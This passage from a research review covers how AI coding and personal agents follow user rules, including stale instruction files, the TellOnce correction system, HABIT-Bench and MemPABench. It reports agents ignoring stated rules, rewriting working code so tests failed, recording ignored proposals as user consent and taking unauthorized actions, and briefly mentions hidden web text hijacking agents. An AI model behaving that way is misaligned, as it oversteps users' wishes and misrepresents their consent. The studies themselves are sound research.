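McMillan noticed this pattern while analysing the data and recommends that others replicate it before relying on it. Newer models may also do better. Opus 4.7 complied 82% of the time when it produced code, but it ran on a later version of Claude Code, which may explain part of the improvement.

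McMillan found no detectable effect of file length between 25 and 500 lines, although Anthropic recommends fewer than 200 because it says agents follow longer files less reliably. Compliance was lowest with the shortest file, at 60.0%. Moving the rule within the file made no detectable difference, nor did adding a second file that forbade such comments. The experiment tracked only one rule, so it can't show how well an agent follows many at once.

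These results look worse than those of Gloaguen and colleagues partly because the rule applied more often. An agent needs uv once or twice in a task, whereas McMillan's larger tasks required the comment in about 16 functions. Many standing constraints also apply repeatedly within a task. If an agent asks before 95% of deletions, and each lapse is independent, it has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of asking before every one of 20 deletions.

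### What the files contain and how they go out of date

Most instruction files mainly describe how a project works. In *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 2,303 files from 1,925 projects and classified a sample of 332 by hand. Of the sample, 75.9% covered testing procedures, 70.8% gave details of how to write the code and 68.1% described the software's structure, but only 14.8% covered security. Developers also add far more text than they remove, so old lines tend to stay. A typical change to a CLAUDE.md file added 57 words, while the typical deletion was under 15 words for every type of file.

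Some of those lines become wrong as the code changes. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, checked whether names of functions, files and other items in the instructions still appeared in the code. They found outdated references in 23.0% of 356 projects. The problem is smaller than that figure suggests, because the affected projects typically had only one outdated reference, and just 1.3% of all the references were outdated. One of the researchers inspected 50 of the flagged references by hand and found that only 32 were clearly outdated. Treude and Baltes present the 23.0% as a sign that automatic checking is feasible, not as a precise estimate of how common the problem is.

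A larger study supports the milder reading. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) checked 41,090 mentions of files and folders in instruction files and estimated that 2.2% were real errors. The rate was 3.5% in the same projects' README files, which developers write for people. Developers eventually fixed 61% of the mentions that became wrong when code moved.

Even a few outdated lines can cause errors, because agents act on them. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a project in which an outdated specification led an agent to calculate combat damage with code the developers had already replaced. The result looked correct, and the developers discovered the error only in testing.

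Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file required one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, the file might contain "Use print() for progress messages" although the code had moved to a different logging system. Claude Code and Codex then added a feature to each project. The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's own tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

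Xu and Wu attribute this to the agent's software, which delivers the file as an instruction but the code as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority, so that hidden text on a web page can't take control of an agent. The same training leads agents to give the code less authority than an outdated line in the file. When Xu and Wu added a sentence to the user's own file telling the agent to follow the existing code if the code disagreed with the documentation, the agents followed the code in 91.4% of choices, up from 4.2%.

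That sentence is risky as a general policy because a rule can conflict with the code without being out of date. Ghimire and Damian also examined 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which others, and 33 were already broken on the day the developers wrote them. Such rules often describe a structure the team wants but has not yet built. One of their illustrations is "Do not import 'moment'; we are replacing it", where moment is a software library. An agent that follows existing code over the rule would see moment throughout the project and keep using it. Every file in Xu and Wu's experiment was out of date, so their results can't show how often the sentence would cause this mistake. Giving the reason for a rule, as the moment rule does, at least lets the agent tell whether the rule describes a planned change or is out of date.

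Personal constraints are harder to check because there is often no code to compare them with. Claude Code has a command that searches instruction files for contradictions, instructions meant for older models, and references to missing files, and proposes edits for the user to approve. It could find a reference to a folder that no longer exists, but it can't detect that Priya has bought a faster laptop.

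## TellOnce: turning a user's corrections into checked rules

An instruction file contains only the rules that someone thought to write down, but users also reveal rules when they complain about something an agent has just done. TellOnce, a system that runs alongside a coding agent such as Claude Code or Codex, turns those complaints into rules for later sessions and, where it can, checks the agent's work against them. Zhou and colleagues, who built it, also measured how often agents repeat a mistake after the user has corrected it.

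### Remembering a correction and acting on it

The researchers started with 32 transcripts of one person's work with coding agents over about two months. Each transcript was roughly a million tokens (words or parts of words) long. The researchers found 142 cases where the user's correction conflicted with something the agent had done. They turned 19 cases into test tasks and used the other 123 to build stores of rules and memories. No task stated the preference it tested, so the agent had to get that preference from a store or satisfy it by chance. Six models attempted the tasks, which had 29 checks in total, such as whether the agent had cleaned up after itself.

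| What the agent had to go on | Checks satisfied |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 31.6% |
| Up to five memories retrieved by Mem0, a memory system for agents | 42.5% |
| The relevant rules, as text | 54.0% |
| All 29 rules, as text | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules, with explicit conditions and a check on the result | 70.1% |

Poor retrieval may explain part of Mem0's low score, but it can't explain why agents passed only 55.0% of the checks when every rule was in the context window. Narrowing the list to the relevant rules didn't help either, since the one-point difference is only about two of 174 judgements. Zhou and colleagues call this failure to follow available rules the "access–compliance gap". In some of the failures, the agent recognized the preference but gave it less weight than finishing the task.

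The best condition added both explicit conditions and a check, so this test can't show how much each contributed.

### From a complaint to a rule

The researchers paraphrase one of the user's corrections as "You left debug files again. Clean them before stopping." Debug files are temporary files that help a programmer track down a fault. Mem0 would store a note that the user prefers these files cleaned up, but the note would not include a test for whether the finished work complies.

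TellOnce first asks a language model whether the message might contain a reusable correction, and the model leans towards yes when in doubt. Here the best clue is the word "again". The model then reads the recent conversation to work out what "them" refers to. It notes what the user objects to (leaving debug files behind) and what is still acceptable (creating them). It has to support its reading with exact quotations from the user's message, which makes it harder to invent a rule the user never asked for.

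TellOnce then sets the rule's scope. In the researchers' example, the cleanup rule applies to any task that may create files in the workspace, and the text version covers only files introduced during the task. Without that second limit, an agent told to remove temporary files might delete some that a colleague still needs. If the model can't reliably determine what the user wants or where it applies, TellOnce creates no rule. The user may then have to complain again, but that is usually better than having an agent enforce a guess.

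The researchers tested this stage on 192 instructions: 24 recurring requests, each phrased in eight ways. The model correctly rejected all 48 one-off instructions and held back all 24 that didn't make clear when the rule should apply. It accepted 113 of the 120 lasting instructions. Its version of the rule matched the user's meaning in 105 of those 120, so one in eight was lost or distorted.

TellOnce then compares the new rule with the ones already in the library. Suppose the user later writes, "Keep the logs if a test fails." TellOnce should attach this to the cleanup rule as an exception, because a separate rule would contradict it. If the user writes, "Leave the debug files this time, I want to look at them," TellOnce should change only the current task and leave the stored rule as it is. On 16 real corrections from three users, TellOnce chose the right kind of update 15 times, but chose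 both the right kind of update and the right existing rule only 13 times. Most errors came when several stored rules were similar.

### From a rule to a check

TellOnce then tries to turn the rule into a check, with four possible outcomes:

| Type of rule | What TellOnce does with it |
|---|---|
| Simple, applies everywhere and has no exceptions, such as a word limit | A short program checks it |
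| Needs interpretation | A language model checks it against written criteria |
| Clear, but TellOnce can't build a reliable check | The agent sees it as text, with no check |
| Ambiguous | TellOnce leaves it inactive, so the agent never sees it |

The cleanup rule needs a language model, because a program can't determine from the name "test2.py" whether a file is scratch work or part of the project. The check would run just before the agent hands over its work and count any leftover temporary file as a violation. It would also need a record of which files the agent created, since the final folder doesn't show who put them there.

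Before TellOnce activates a check, a language model writes three to nine examples to test it on. For the cleanup rule, these might include a folder with a leftover debug log, a clean folder, and a task where the rule doesn't apply because the agent only answered a question. A separate call to the model labels the examples without seeing the intended answers and judges whether the check preserves the rule's meaning. TellOnce then runs the check on every example and activates it only if all the results agree. If they don't, it can revise the check for up to three rounds.

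This is a demanding test, but a language model generates the examples, so any type of leftover file missing from them will go untested.

Many rules never get a check. In a separate trial with 31 rules, 19 could not be judged reliably from what the software could observe, and TellOnce correctly declined to build checks for them. Eight of the other 12 ended up with a check that passed all its examples. Only about a quarter of the rules in this trial therefore received a check, the feature that most distinguishes TellOnce from a list of instructions.

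### In a later task

Suppose three weeks later the user asks the agent to find out why a web page loads slowly. TellOnce selects the rules that seem relevant and adds them to the agent's context, with a reminder that the user's current instructions take precedence. It misses more relevant rules as the library grows, finding 93.3% of them with 47 rules in the library and 80.0% with 497. If it misses the cleanup rule here, the agent won't see the rule and TellOnce probably won't check it.

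If TellOnce selects the rule and finds a leftover log, it sends the work back with an explanation. It can ask for up to three revisions per user message, and the agent can dispute the verdict once by offering evidence. If there is too little evidence to judge, the result is "unknown" and the agent can deliver its work. TellOnce records any violation that remains after the last revision.

A check at the end is fine for debug files, because the agent can still delete them. For the laptop owner's rule about photos, the check has to run before the deletion, as a hook does. TellOnce can do this if the surrounding software passes it the proposed command.

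The publicly released plugins have less control than the version in the experiments. In Claude Code, when a language model judges that the agent has broken a rule, the plugin can send an alert that the agent sees with the user's next message. The agent would learn about the debug files after it had finished.

### The main experiment

Zhou and colleagues tested the whole process on two sets of tasks. In ClawArena, the agent answers a series of questions about a workspace whose contents change along the way. In the part of MemoryArena that they used, it plans trips for groups of travellers. A language model played three users, each with a hidden profile of preferences, conditions and exceptions. During a learning phase, the simulated user could correct the agent at most once per question. The researchers then froze what each system had learned and set new tasks without corrections. They counted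 one violation for each question on which the agent broke at least one applicable preference.

The strongest competing method was *PGMem* (2026), which stores remembered episodes and signs of the user's preferences in one linked graph, so it can represent how a newer sign revises an older preference. The table gives the percentage of questions with a violation. In the two "as text" columns, the agent had the rules TellOnce had learned but no checks.

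| Tasks and model | No memory | Mem0 | PGMem | All rules as text | Selected rules as text | Full TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8 | 83.1 | 73.6 | 54.6 | 49.8 | 34.7 |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 93.0 | 81.5 | 58.7 | 55.5 | 39.2 |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8 | 96.1 | 88.1 | 86.3 | 84.7 | 68.8 |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5 | 53.6 | 36.5 | 16.8 | 14.3 | 13.6 |
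| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2 | 47.5 | 15.6 | 16.9 | 14.1 | 12.6 |
| MemoryArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8 | 33.8 | 32.7 | 18.2 | 17.2 | 14.5 |

TellOnce had the fewest violations in all six rows, but its three-point lead over PGMem with GPT-5.6 Sol on MemoryArena is weak evidence of a real difference because there were only three simulated users. Following the preferences did little harm to task performance, as TellOnce scored within about 1.6 points of the best rival every time. Agents using TellOnce still broke a preference on more than a third of ClawArena questions with GPT-5.6 Luna, and on more than two thirds with Claude Haiku 4.5.

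The two text columns show where the improvement comes from. With GPT-5.6 Luna on ClawArena, TellOnce's rate was 38.9 points below PGMem's. Giving the agent the learned rules as text accounts for 19.0 of those points, selecting the relevant ones for 4.8, and checking and revision for 15.1. On MemoryArena with the same model, the text alone accounts for 19.7 of 22.9 points, and checking adds less than one. By contrast, with Claude Haiku 4.5 on ClawArena, the rules as text hardly improved on PGMem, but checking removed another 15.9 points. Checks seem to be most valuable when the agent wouldn't otherwise follow a clearly written rule.

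Some of TellOnce's advantage over PGMem may come from the amount of text it could show the agent. PGMem retrieved one passage at a time, while TellOnce could provide up to 24,000 characters of rules. TellOnce also made extra calls to a language model to learn, select and check rules, and the researchers did not give the two systems equal amounts of computation.

TellOnce was also tested with ordinary feedback on how to get a coding task right. On 49 new tasks, the average quality of the agent's first attempt rose from 36.4 to 38.2 with GPT-5.6 Luna and from 37.0 to 38.6 with GPT-5.6 Sol. These small gains are unsurprising, since advice about one bug is less likely to apply to the next task than a rule about cleaning up is.

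### Reasons for caution

One model, GPT-6 Luna, played the users, learned the rules, ran the checks and graded the results. This favors an agent that revises its work until GPT-6 Luna approves it. The researchers reduced the problem by having the grader work from the users' hidden profiles without seeing TellOnce's rules or verdicts. But if the model misreads a preference the same way when checking and grading, the error will count as a success.

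The simulated users are also only partly realistic. Zhou and colleagues compared their simulator with 790 moments from the work of five AI researchers, who had corrected the agent in 357 of them. The simulator objected in 95% of the moments when the researcher had, and it stayed silent in 94% of the rest. However, its complaint matched the preference behind the real one only 67% of the time. Its complaints are probably also clearer than those of a tired programmer.

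The first test, with the debug files, has a different weakness, because all of its preferences come from one person. The researchers chose this to keep differences between users out of the results, and they don't claim the percentages are typical.

There is little evidence about how well TellOnce works when a user changes their mind more than once. The 16 corrections described above are the main test of its updates, and nobody has tracked its rules through months of real use. TellOnce would also miss any change that the user never mentions.

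### Which rules agents break

These failures are compatible with the finding by Gloaguen and colleagues that agents follow instruction files well, because that finding rests on how much more often agents use a tool when the file mentions it. Putting all the rules in context raised compliance in the debug-file test from 31.6% to 55.0%, so by the same standard those agents also followed their rules, even though they still failed to comply nearly half the time.

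The rules in that test were also unusually hard, because the researchers kept only preferences that had caused trouble repeatedly. The 55.0% therefore probably understates how well agents follow a typical user's rules. It is still relevant to TellOnce, which is meant for rules that agents keep breaking.

Agents also follow some types of rule less reliably than others. *ZORO* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that attaches a developer's rules to the steps of the agent's plan. The agent must submit evidence that it followed the strict rules before it can go on to the next step. With the rules only in AGENTS.md, the agent followed 59% of those about how the code should look but 35% of those about how to work, such as asking for confirmation before a destructive action. An agent can pick up a coding style from the code around it, but finished code doesn't show whether anyone asked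 for confirmation. Most of the standing constraints a user cares about are rules about how to work. Requiring evidence raised compliance to 75% for code and 87% for ways of working, but used about four times as many tokens as usual.

Zoro did much worse in the TellOnce experiment, where its violation rate on ClawArena was 99% or more with every model, about the same as with no memory. One possible reason is that Zoro works by using coding plans, which a series of questions doesn't include.

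Some violations come from the wording of the rule, and a check on that wording would enforce the wrong thing more reliably. In a study with 12 experienced programmers, Ma and colleagues let participants comment on how the agent had applied each rule and then approve a rewritten version. Of the 56 rules that participants used in both of their tasks, the agent applied 13 incorrectly in the first task. After the rewriting, it applied 12 of those 13 correctly in the second.

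Software can also build checks directly from an instruction file, without waiting for a correction. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) uses a language model to convert the rules in such files into small programs, some of which block forbidden commands before they run. On 300 bug-fixing tasks, 88.3% of the agent's final changes broke no rule, compared with 67.0% when the agent only had the file in its context. The figure was 50.3% when a second model reviewed the work against the file and gave feedback in ordinary language, which suggests that asking a model for a general review is risky. TellOnce's checkers have a narrower task, because they use criteria for each rule and must quote their evidence.

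The 88.3% is somewhat inflated because Sharma used the same checks to guide the agent and to measure its compliance. Some of the checks were also wrong. People inspected 384 of the violations that the checks had flagged in existing code and judged 83% to be correct. The errors arise partly because ContextCov interprets ambiguous rules strictly, so "Use pnpm" blocks three other package managers in every folder. TellOnce instead leaves an ambiguous rule inactive. Strict interpretation makes more sense for a rule against deleting things, because after a false alarm the user only has to answer one question. For a rule about package managers, it may just stop the agent from working.

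### Learning from edits and from whole sessions

Users often correct an agent by fixing its work themselves, without complaining. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduced CIPHER, an early system that learns from these edits. When a user substantially edits a draft, CIPHER asks a language model what preference would explain the edits and stores the answer with a representation of the document. For a new document, it finds the most similar earlier ones (five, in one version), combines the preferences stored with them and uses the result to guide its writing.

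Over 200 rounds with GPT-4 playing the user, CIPHER reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with an agent that learned nothing. Preferences had to be tied to the type of document. Two simpler versions inferred one preference for all documents, and their summaries needed 20% and 35% more editing than those of the agent that learned nothing. The simulated user wanted bullet points for encyclopedia articles and playful stories for news, so any single rule was wrong most of the time. There is little human evidence, although seven evaluators preferred CIPHER's summaries to those of the best rival in 73.3% of 15 comparisons. CIPHER doesn't check drafts before the user sees them, which is reasonable when the user will read and edit them anyway.

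*MULTISESSIONCOLLAB* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026) had agents learn from whole conversations. Each of 100 simulated users had three preferences, such as wanting an outline first or no more than three sentences per reply, and worked through 20 problems with the agent, one per session. After each session, the agent reviewed the conversation and updated its notes on how the user wanted it to behave. The software loaded these notes at the start of the next session and retrieved relevant parts at each turn. After 20 sessions, the notes averaged 216 tokens, about a hundredth the length of the conversations.

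With Llama-3.3-70B, the notes reduced how often a user had to insist on a preference from 2.98 to 1.96 times per session, while Mem0 reduced it to 2.19. The share of problems solved also rose, from 41.8% without memory to 46.4% with the notes, partly because the simulated users refused to make progress until the agent complied. Most of the drop in reminders came in the first five sessions.

Mehri and colleagues also gave an agent the simulated users' exact preferences at the start of every session. It still needed about 1.6 reminders per session, only slightly fewer than the agent that had to learn the preferences. Because the first agent already had them, its reminders reflect failures to comply, much like the failures in the debug-file test.

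Nineteen people then tried the agents over three sessions per condition. The researchers assigned them preferences, and they could add their own. By the third coding session, conversations with the note-taking agent averaged 6.3 turns, compared with 10.1 for the agent without memory. Participants rated the note-taking agent 3.9 out of 5 for following their preferences and the agent without memory 2.6. They found the notes less helpful when the sessions switched between writing, mathematics and code. They also found that the agent followed a preference better when they repeated it during the session than when it relied on its notes.

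## HABIT-Bench: inferring constraints from behaviour the user never explained

TellOnce learns from complaints and CIPHER from edits, so both rely on a sign that the user disliked what the agent did. Often an agent has no such sign and sees only what the user chose. Someone who has booked direct flights for two years may want the agent to book nothing else, or may never have found a connecting flight that saved enough money. *HABIT-Bench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can infer a user's habits from scattered choices and recognize when each habit applies. Given four possible actions, the best memory system tested picked the right one about a third of the time.

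### Why choices are weaker evidence than statements

When a user makes a choice without stating the preference behind it, the agent has to infer the reason, and several reasons usually fit.

The reason for a behaviour may lie in its circumstances. Lu and colleagues wrote pairs of conversations that differ in one detail, such as whether a user bought jasmine tea to drink or as a birthday gift for a sister. The user then asks what to pick up for themselves, and the agent should suggest jasmine tea only if the earlier purchase was for the user. The purchase is identical in both conversations, so an agent that saw only the receipt could not tell them apart. The gift case is less clear than the answer key implies, though, because the user had already mentioned that they were getting into jasmine tea.

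The user may also have had no alternative. *Stated patient preferences for overnight at-home diagnostic assessment of sleep disorders* points out that researchers who observe patients' real choices can learn only about options those patients could get. Similarly, years of bookings with one airline show little about the user's preferences if no other airline flies from their town.

Repeated behaviour can also continue after the user has stopped enjoying it. *On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research* discusses an experiment in which people who often ate popcorn at the cinema kept eating it when it was stale, while people who seldom ate it there stopped. The regulars may have eaten it automatically, or they may have felt that a film was incomplete without popcorn and so still had a reason to eat it. An agent that orders the snacks should stop ordering popcorn in the first case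 and keep ordering it in the second. The user may not even have one consistent preference to infer. *Debiasing or regularisation?* notes that people's choices are systematically inconsistent and vary with context.

Repetition helps with some of these problems but not others. If *n* choices are independent, they change the odds that the user has a preference as follows:

odds after = odds before × (p/q)ⁿ,

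where p is the probability of the choice if the user has the preference and q is the probability if not. Suppose a shop stocks four teas, and someone who prefers jasmine buys it 90% of the time while someone with no preference buys it 25% of the time. Each purchase multiplies the odds by 3.6, and three purchases multiply them by about 47. If the shop stocks only jasmine, p and q are equal, and a hundred purchases leave the odds where they started. The formula also fails if all three purchases were for the same sister, because they are then not independent.

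An agent can also mistake its own suggestion for the user's wish. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that offers to decline all future sales pitches. One user accepts, and another changes the subject. When the next pitch arrives, the assistant should decline it for the first user and ask the second user what to do. Unclear cases are common. In WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, users gave no response to 24.3% of the assistant's proposals and accepted another 41.3% only implicitly.

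Chen and colleagues examined what two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, kept in memory after users ignored a proposal. Of the ignored proposals they stored, the agents recorded 86–100% as confirmed information or facts about the user. This error can reinforce itself, because once the agent acts on the false record and the user doesn't object, the action looks like further evidence that the user wanted it.

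Even strong evidence of a habit does not establish a constraint. Two years of direct flights can show that a user normally flies direct, but not whether a connection would anger the user or merely surprise them.

### Five things to infer

Zhang and colleagues define weak evidence as observations that only partly support a habit or the conditions under which it holds. In their benchmark, an agent has to infer the following:

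- **Default:** what the user normally does, such as booking direct flights.
- **Scope:** where the default applies, perhaps to work trips but not holidays.
- **Exceptions:** departures that don't change the default, such as a stopover to visit a friend.
- **Period of validity:** when the default began and whether another has replaced it.
- **Endorsement:** whether the user adopted the default or the agent only suggested it.

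These cover most of what an agent needs to know about a standing constraint. The main omission is the constraint's strength, because the benchmark tests whether an agent can tell which action fits the user's habits, but not whether it can tell how much harm a wrong action would do.

### How the benchmark works

HABIT-Bench contains 114 synthetic users, 37,152 sessions and 3,328 four-choice questions in food, finance, software and travel. Zhang and colleagues took tasks from existing collections of conversations about cooking, banking, technical support and travel, then invented the users, their habits and their histories. A food user has 130 sessions, 60 of which are ordinary cooking conversations that contain no evidence of the user's habits. A finance user has 540 sessions, about five in six of which contain no such evidence.

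Each food user has seven habits, and ten sessions relate to each one. In one session the assistant offers two options, and in a much later one the user picks between them. The user repeats the choice in three more sessions. Of the other five, two show where the habit stops applying, one contains a one-off exception, one has a discussion that settles nothing, and one has a suggestion that the user rejects.

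Two people independently answered 1,469 of the questions. They saw the relevant sessions but not the intended answers, and a third person settled disagreements. In food, finance and software, the two reviewers chose the same option for at least 99.5% of the questions they both answered, and it was almost always the intended one. In travel, they agreed on 92.8%, and one left 41 questions blank and the other 54 because no single answer seemed defensible. The researchers revised 79 travel questions and had people check them again. The review shows that most of the questions can be answered from the relevant sessions, but it didn't test whether a person could find the evidence among hundreds of sessions.

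The histories are also more explicit than ordinary behaviour. In finance and software especially, users confirm a choice from a list, so the agent mostly reconstructs decisions instead of guessing at motives. An agent that fails with these histories would probably do no better with a bare record of purchases.

### One question about vegetables

One food user's history begins in March 2025, when the assistant suggests preparing raw vegetables as either thin half-moons near the edge or diagonal slivers in a loose band along one side. The user asks to keep the options in that order but doesn't choose one. In June, 42 sessions later, the user selects "the second option from the earlier pair", the slivers, and ten days later confirms that they also suit another dish.

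In early July, the assistant prepares a shared platter that people will eat one piece at a time. It arranges uneven cubes in separate patches, and the user accepts this. Two days later, the vegetables accompany soup and are cut into slivers again. In August, the user accepts half-moons for one salad packed in advance, but tells the assistant not to assume the same for every salad.

The user now asks how to cut cucumber and carrot for a crudité platter.

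| Option | Why an agent might choose it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven cubes in separate patches | The user accepted them for a shared platter | Correct |
| Diagonal slivers along one side | They are the user's usual choice | Wrong, because the habit doesn't extend to shared platters |
| Rounds scattered over the surface | They are an ordinary way to cut cucumber and carrot | Wrong, because nothing in the history supports them |
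| Half-moons near the edge | They are the user's most recent choice | Wrong, because the user allowed them for one packed salad only |

An agent that follows the most frequent choice will pick slivers, and one that follows the latest choice will pick half-moons. To answer correctly, the agent has to notice that a crudité platter is more like the July platter than like the soup. It also needs the March session to know what "the second option" was.

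The correct answer is based on a single accepted platter, which is weak evidence for a rule. A real user might be happy with slivers, and would lose little if the agent guessed wrong. For a more serious choice, such as which bank account to pay from, an agent with so little evidence should ask, but the benchmark doesn't offer that option here.

### Results by domain

Zhang and colleagues tested eight memory methods, including Mem0 and A-MEM, which stores interactions as linked notes. Each method processed a user's sessions in order and passed the information it selected as relevant to a language model, which picked an answer. The two main models were Qwen3-235B-A22B and GLM-5.3-Flash. The table gives the percentage of correct answers; random guessing would score 25%. For each domain, "best memory" is the highest score among the eight methods, and the bottom row gives the highest average of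 any single method.

| Domain | Qwen3, no memory | Qwen3, best memory | Qwen3, compressed history | GLM, no memory | GLM, best memory | GLM, compressed history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 22.4 | 42.7 | 48.3 | 23.8 | 36.7 | 45.6 |
| Finance | 23.5 | 23.3 | 20.5 | 23.0 | 28.3 | 33.8 |
| Software | 24.9 | 25.9 | 21.8 | 22.5 | 25.4 | 37.5 |
| Travel | 28.3 | 41.4 | 33.4 | 32.5 | 54.6 | 51.1 |
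| Average | 24.8 | 33.1 | 31.0 | 25.4 | 33.6 | 42.0 |

A-MEM with GLM had the highest average of any memory method, at 33.61%. Memory clearly helped in food and travel but made little difference in finance and software. With Qwen3, all eight methods scored slightly lower in finance than the model did without memory.

Finance and software questions combine two or three habits, often as they stood on a particular date. In one question, the agent must prepare a record using the procedures in force on 16 May 2023 for a missing bank card and an account review. The user replaced both procedures in 2025, so an agent that retrieves only the newest choices gets both wrong. Several of these demands change at once between domains, so we can't tell from comparing domains which one caused the errors.

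Elaborate memory systems had almost no advantage over simple search. A standard keyword search averaged 32.5% with Qwen3, and a search by meaning averaged 33.2% with GLM. GLM did much better with a compressed version of the whole history, reaching 41.98%. This may be partly because the compressed history contains more text. In a separate run with a smaller Qwen model, it supplied about 33,000 tokens per question, compared with about 2,900 for A-MEM and 107 for Mem0. More text doesn't always help, though, since Qwen3 averaged slightly less with the compressed history than with A-MEM.

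### Finding the evidence and drawing the conclusion

A wrong answer could result from the memory system failing to provide the relevant sessions or from the model misinterpreting them. To separate these causes, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3 the relevant sessions directly. In another condition, they gave it the habit and the action that the habit required.

| Domain | No memory | Relevant sessions supplied | Habit and required action supplied |
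|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 22.4% | 58.3% | 98.4% |
| Finance | 23.5% | 42.9% | 98.5% |
| Software | 24.9% | 39.3% | 99.3% |
| Travel | 28.3% | 55.5% | 99.2% |

When the model is given the sessions, it no longer has to search for them, so the remaining errors come from inferring the habit and deciding whether it applies. When it is given the habit and the action, it only has to match the action to one of the four options, which it can do almost perfectly. No condition gave the model the habit but left it to work out the action, so the experiment can't separate a failure to infer a habit from a failure to apply it.

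On average, Qwen3 scored 33.1% with the best memory method, 49.0% when given the relevant sessions and 98.9% when given the habit and action. Better search would recover about 16 points, but the larger loss, about 50 points, occurs after the relevant sessions are found. Ambiguous questions can't explain most of that loss, because human reviewers given the relevant sessions rarely missed the intended answer in food, finance or software.

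### Stronger models and real people

Neither main model was among the strongest available in October 2026, and GLM ran at a low reasoning setting. A better model might infer more from the same sessions. *JARVIS-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much, although it tests preferences in general and not when a habit applies. It collected 28 to 44 days of activity logs from each of 42 real people, who also answered 100 four-choice questions about preferences they had not stated in the logs. It then tested how well 54 models could predict the answers.

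Without any history, the models averaged 34.8%, probably because they could guess what most people prefer. With the full log they averaged 47.2%, and the best reached 55.0%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 73.2% when it also had a profile of the person and a deliberately vague summary of their survey answers. Stronger models do better, but even with this extra information, which no real agent would have, the best one was wrong about a quarter of the time. Some of those errors may be unavoidable, since people don't always answer consistently.

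About half the events in the logs are synthetic. A language model wrote them to reflect the person's survey answers through actions, which makes the preferences easier to infer. Removing these events lowered four models' accuracy with the log by 2 to 11 points.

### Learning when to ask

Some of the most useful standing constraints concern how the agent deals with the user, including when it should ask before acting. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces MemPABench, which tests whether agents learn these constraints from a user's reactions. For example, one user may want the agent to send messages without approval, while another wants to approve every draft. Users also differ on whether the agent should guess missing details, ask for them all at once or ask for them one at a time, and on whether it should contact them unprompted.

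The benchmark has four simulated users, based on characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office* under different names. Each has 14 such preferences at work and 14 in personal life, and some differ between the two. Across 99 sessions covering four months, the user reacts to what the agent does but never states the preference itself. Five of each user's preferences change during that time, each after something goes wrong.

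Random selection would pick the right setting 45.2% of the time. Averaged over four models, agents without memory picked it 49.6% of the time. The memory systems Mem0 and MemOS and a plain search over past messages all scored about 50%. Agents did clearly better only with a file of notes that they read in full each time, scoring 59.2%.

The three search-based systems mostly found messages about similar tasks rather than the user's complaints about how the agent behaved. Li and colleagues checked a sample of what agents saw before choosing a setting. An applicable preference appeared in 7 of 334 cases with the search-based systems, compared with 60 of 111 with the notes file. In one case, a user had objected to an unprompted reminder. Every system had stored the objection, but only the agent with the notes file saw it and stayed silent the next time.

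The notes file also made agents less accurate when a user wanted different things at work and at home. Agents with the file chose correctly in both settings 14.4% of the time, compared with 21.8% for agents without memory. In a personal session, one user asked the agent to handle one task at a time. The agent recorded this as a general rule and then applied it at work, where the user wanted related topics handled together.

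When Li and colleagues told the agents the right setting, the agents selected it almost every time but didn't always act on it. They behaved as required in only 60% of cases for the five hardest settings, against 95% for the rest. Two of the five were about asking for missing details, and the agents mostly asked too little and acted on assumptions. A hook would be safer for a user who wants the agent to ask first. The exact percentages deserve some caution because the simulated users were only four television characters, a narrow sample.

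### Rules for storing an inference

If inferences are this unreliable, an agent needs rules about which ones to keep. Alibaba's *Qwen-Audio-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes one set, for a voice agent that also works in cars and on desktop computers. An optional learning process stores an inferred preference only if consistent evidence supports it across sessions. The user's current request overrides anything in memory, and stated preferences override inferred ones. If the user rejects a preference, the agent can't add it again automatically. The software also stops a delayed background update from overwriting a newer correction.

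Suppose an agent infers from several bookings that the user wants only direct flights. If the user then says, "I don't mind a stop," that statement overrides the inference, and later direct bookings can't restore it. Otherwise, the user might have to reject the same inference every few months.

Requiring evidence from several sessions would keep the agent from treating a single gift of tea as a preference. It helps less when the same cause is behind the choice every time, as with the shop that stocks only jasmine. It could even reinforce a mistake if the agent counts choices it suggested itself. Alibaba tested the voice agent on 134 tasks in a simulated car, but those tests measured task success and speed, so they provide no evidence about how well the memory rules work.

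Chen and colleagues address the agent's own suggestions more directly. They added a ledger that records who proposed each arrangement, whether the user accepted it, where it applies and which part of the conversation supports the entry. Before a consequential action, the software checks the ledger and, if necessary, the original conversation. They tested this on matched pairs of histories, in which the user accepted a proposal in one and ignored the same proposal in the other. With one memory system and a Qwen model, the agent handled both histories correctly in 51% of pairs, up from 21%. Unauthorized actions fell from 44% to 8%.

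Even with the ledger, the agent got about half of the pairs wrong. A mistaken permission is usually riskier than a mistaken restriction, so it makes sense to let an agent infer a restriction from a few consistent choices but require the user's explicit agreement before it records a permission.

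## The automatic-purchase study: one rule for everyone or a limit for each person

HABIT-Bench tests whether an agent can work out what a user normally chooses. An agent that can do this must still decide whether it may make that choice without asking. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) studies this decision for shopping agents, comparing one rule for all shoppers with a separate limit learned for each person.

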